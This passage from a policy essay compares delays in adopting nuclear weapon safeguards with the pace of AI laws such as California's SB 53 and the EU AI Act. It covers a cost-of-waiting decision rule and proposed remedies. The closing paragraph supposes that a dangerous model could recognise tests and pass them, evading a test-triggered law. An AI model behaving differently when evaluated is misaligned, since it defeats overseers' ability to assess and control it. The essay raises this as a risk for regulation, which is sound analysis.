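A government that acts now pays C. A government that waits pays nothing if the risk is not real, but if the risk is real, it suffers the expected harm and then pays for the safeguard anyway. The average cost of waiting is therefore p(C + hD). Waiting is better only if this is less than C, which simplifies to

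(1 − p)C > phD

The left side is the average saving from not buying an unneeded safeguard, and the right side is the average harm during the delay. With p = 0.2, h = 0.05 and C = 1, the saving is 0.8 and the harm is 0.01D, so the government should act now if D is above 80 and wait if it is below. For example, the harm is 10 if D = 1,000, but only 0.5 if D = 50.

This version assumes that waiting a year gives a definite answer, that the safeguard works fully and costs the same next year, and that the government cannot get its money back. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with D = 50.

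| Change | Average saving from waiting | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | Wait |
| The year has only a 25% chance of settling the question, and otherwise the government buys the safeguard anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 | Act now |
| The safeguard prevents only half of the harm | 0.8 | 0.25 | Wait |
| The safeguard costs three times as much next year | 0.8 | 0.9 | Act now |
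| The government recovers 90% of the cost if the risk is not real | 0.08 | 0.5 | Act now |

If governments would learn nothing by waiting, the saving is zero and they have no reason to delay. Officials who ask for another study should therefore be able to say which result would change their minds. The case for waiting is stronger when a safeguard only partly works, but this matters less when the possible disaster is very large. With D = 1,000, even a safeguard that prevented a tenth of the harm would be worth adopting at once (1.0 against 0.8).

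A safeguard can become more expensive during a delay, as happened with the W88 warhead once the government had designed and built it with conventional explosive. The rule also gives equal weight to a small, certain loss and a rare catastrophe with the same average loss. A government that especially wants to avoid irreversible disasters should act sooner than the rule implies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of how they would happen. Forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, and the effects of policies are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as less speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half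 of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they knew they were safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the inputs are guesses, but a government does not always need to know p precisely. It should act now if

p > C ÷ (C + hD)

In the example, the threshold is about 2% when D = 1,000 and about 29% when D = 50. Two experts who put p at 5% and 50% would both recommend acting in the first case but disagree in the second. If their estimates were 0.1% and 10%, they would disagree about the larger disaster. The rule cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows that they need to investigate p.

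### How long four AI laws took

Legislatures have already passed several laws on advanced AI, some much faster than others. In the table, the time for the Illinois law starts in June 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues reported that the state's policymakers were considering a similar bill.

| Law | Proposed | Became law | Takes effect | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | about 12 months |
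| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | about 22 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | by June 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | at least 18 months; at least 30 for audits |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | about 51 months; 63 for enforcement |

California acted fastest. A legislator introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and it became law on September 29, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The bill's most important requirements were added late. The California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the duty to publish safety frameworks among the Assembly's amendments of September 5, less than four months before the law took effect.

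That speed is slightly misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the debate over it probably made the next one quicker to write and easier to pass.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement at least partly covers models like the unreleased ones behind OpenAI's security incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

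New York's law resembles California's but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, The Paypers reports. Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The EU AI Act took much longer than California's law but gives the regulator more power. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin a year later, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report. The Act allows the Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that California's law does not contain.

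The Defense Department took 52 months to answer Fowler's letter. California acted in less than a quarter of that time. The European Union took almost as long as the Defense Department, or 11 months longer than it if the count runs to the start of enforcement. But the European law covers many more uses of AI and had to satisfy 27 countries, so the comparison does not show that the Europeans were careless about time.

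### A remedy for each cause of delay

The causes of the delays in adopting nuclear safeguards suggest what a good AI law should contain. Some remedies for these causes already exist, but no single law includes them all.

| Nuclear cause of delay | Remedy | Closest provision in the four laws |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon waited for new weapons instead of fixing old ones | Deadlines for older systems | EU: models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027 |
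| Repairs competed with new weapons for money | Money reserved for repairs | None known |
| The service that used a weapon led its safety reviews | Independent testers | Illinois: annual audits from 2028 |
| Warnings did not reach the secretaries | Direct access to senior officials | EU: a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office |
| Speaking up could damage a career | Protection for those who warn | California and EU: whistleblower protection |
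| Critics had to prove that a weapon was unsafe | Burden of proof on the developer | No full equivalent |

A deadline for older systems would have prevented the Pentagon from waiting indefinitely for replacements. The European deadline gives companies two years, which is generous for software but much shorter than the wait for ENDS. However, governments cannot enforce it on every copy of a model whose weights are already public, so they have to rely more on resilience for those models.

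The lack of reserved money is the most surprising gap, because funding was a problem throughout the history of nuclear safeguards. Locks for nuclear weapons in Europe spread quickly, partly because they had their own budget. A government could similarly set aside funds to help hospitals and utilities repair weaknesses that AI exposes. It could also require developers to keep enough staff and computing power available to fix serious faults in their models, even during a launch.

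Independent auditors can find problems that a developer has missed or ignored, but they have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. The House panel addressed a similar conflict by barring reviewers from examining weapons they were helping to develop. An AI law could let a regulator assign the auditors and charge the developer for their work.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's law protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employers about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such warnings and share them with their officers and directors at least every three months. By comparison, Peurifoy waited almost 17 months for a briefing to reach the two secretaries. Directors may still choose to launch a model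 after hearing a warning, so employees also need to be able to go to someone outside the company.

The burden of proof is the hardest remedy to write into law, because the law has to state how much safety a developer must prove. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have been setting this standard themselves and that democratic institutions should set it instead. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should measure a risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

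Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Developers could not show that they met a strict numerical limit, so imposing one would amount to a ban on advanced models. A more practical rule would require developers to show that they had tested for specific dangers and that their safeguards had held up against independent attackers. A named official would then have to accept the remaining risk in writing, much as the Nuclear Weapons Council's 1989 procedure left the decision to the defense secretary.

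### Measures that can start at once

Reporting and testing requirements are the easiest measures to defend early. They cost little compared with a serious accident, they help governments make better decisions later, and a legislature can repeal them if they prove useless. If the risk is not real, a government that can cancel a measure loses only a small part of its cost, so under the decision rule, acting now is often better even when p is low.

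The main argument against safety reports and tests is that they can create false confidence. The president's annual reports listed the SRAM-A missile's safety problem for two years before anyone took the missile off alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney did so 16 days after the dispute became public. AI companies could also create false confidence by publishing long safety reports that few people read and passing tests that do not predict how their models behave in use. This risk is a better reason to publish the findings and require officials to respond by a fixed date than to do without the information.

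Emergency powers, such as the power to suspend a model for a few weeks, can also take effect quickly. They resemble Fowler's proposal to limit alerts while engineers worked on a lasting fix. As in the earlier calculation, an immediate restriction can do more good than a perfect fix that arrives years later.

However, governments may be reluctant to give up emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan call government action "extraordinary" when it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order could easily do all three. They mention that terrorist attacks after the invention of dynamite helped expand government surveillance in the United States. A legislature can reduce this danger by passing the emergency law in advance and requiring published reasons for each order, quick court review and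 an automatic expiry date.

### Measures that are costly or hard to undo

Licensing would require a company to get permission before it trained or released certain models, and a ban would forbid some models. The best argument for such measures is that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so the decision to release them may be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. A licensing requirement would also apply equally to competitors in the same country, so a careful company would not fall behind a reckless one there. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify government limits on what companies can sell.

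Kapoor and Narayanan reply that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They think these restrictions would delay the ability's spread by a few months at most. Licensing could also leave a few companies in control of the technology, and the country's defences would then depend on those companies making no serious mistakes.

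A delay of a few months can still be valuable if people use it well. If a new model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, delaying its release by three months could let banks and hospitals repair many of those weaknesses first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The case for a licence is therefore strongest when the danger is specific and defenders know what to do with the extra time, and much weaker when a government is worried about AI in general and has no plan for the delay.

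Governments can also prepare for licensing without imposing it yet. A legislature could pass a law that takes effect only if certain evidence appears, such as independent tests showing that a model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Lawmakers would settle the definitions, penalties and appeals in advance, so the time between a finding and a restriction could fall from a year or more to a few weeks. Many AI companies make similar "if-then" commitments in their safety frameworks.

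A law that takes effect when tests show a model is dangerous depends on those tests, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. A dangerous model might therefore pass the tests and fail to trigger the law. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by adding other triggers, such as a serious incident or a developer's inability to rule out the danger.
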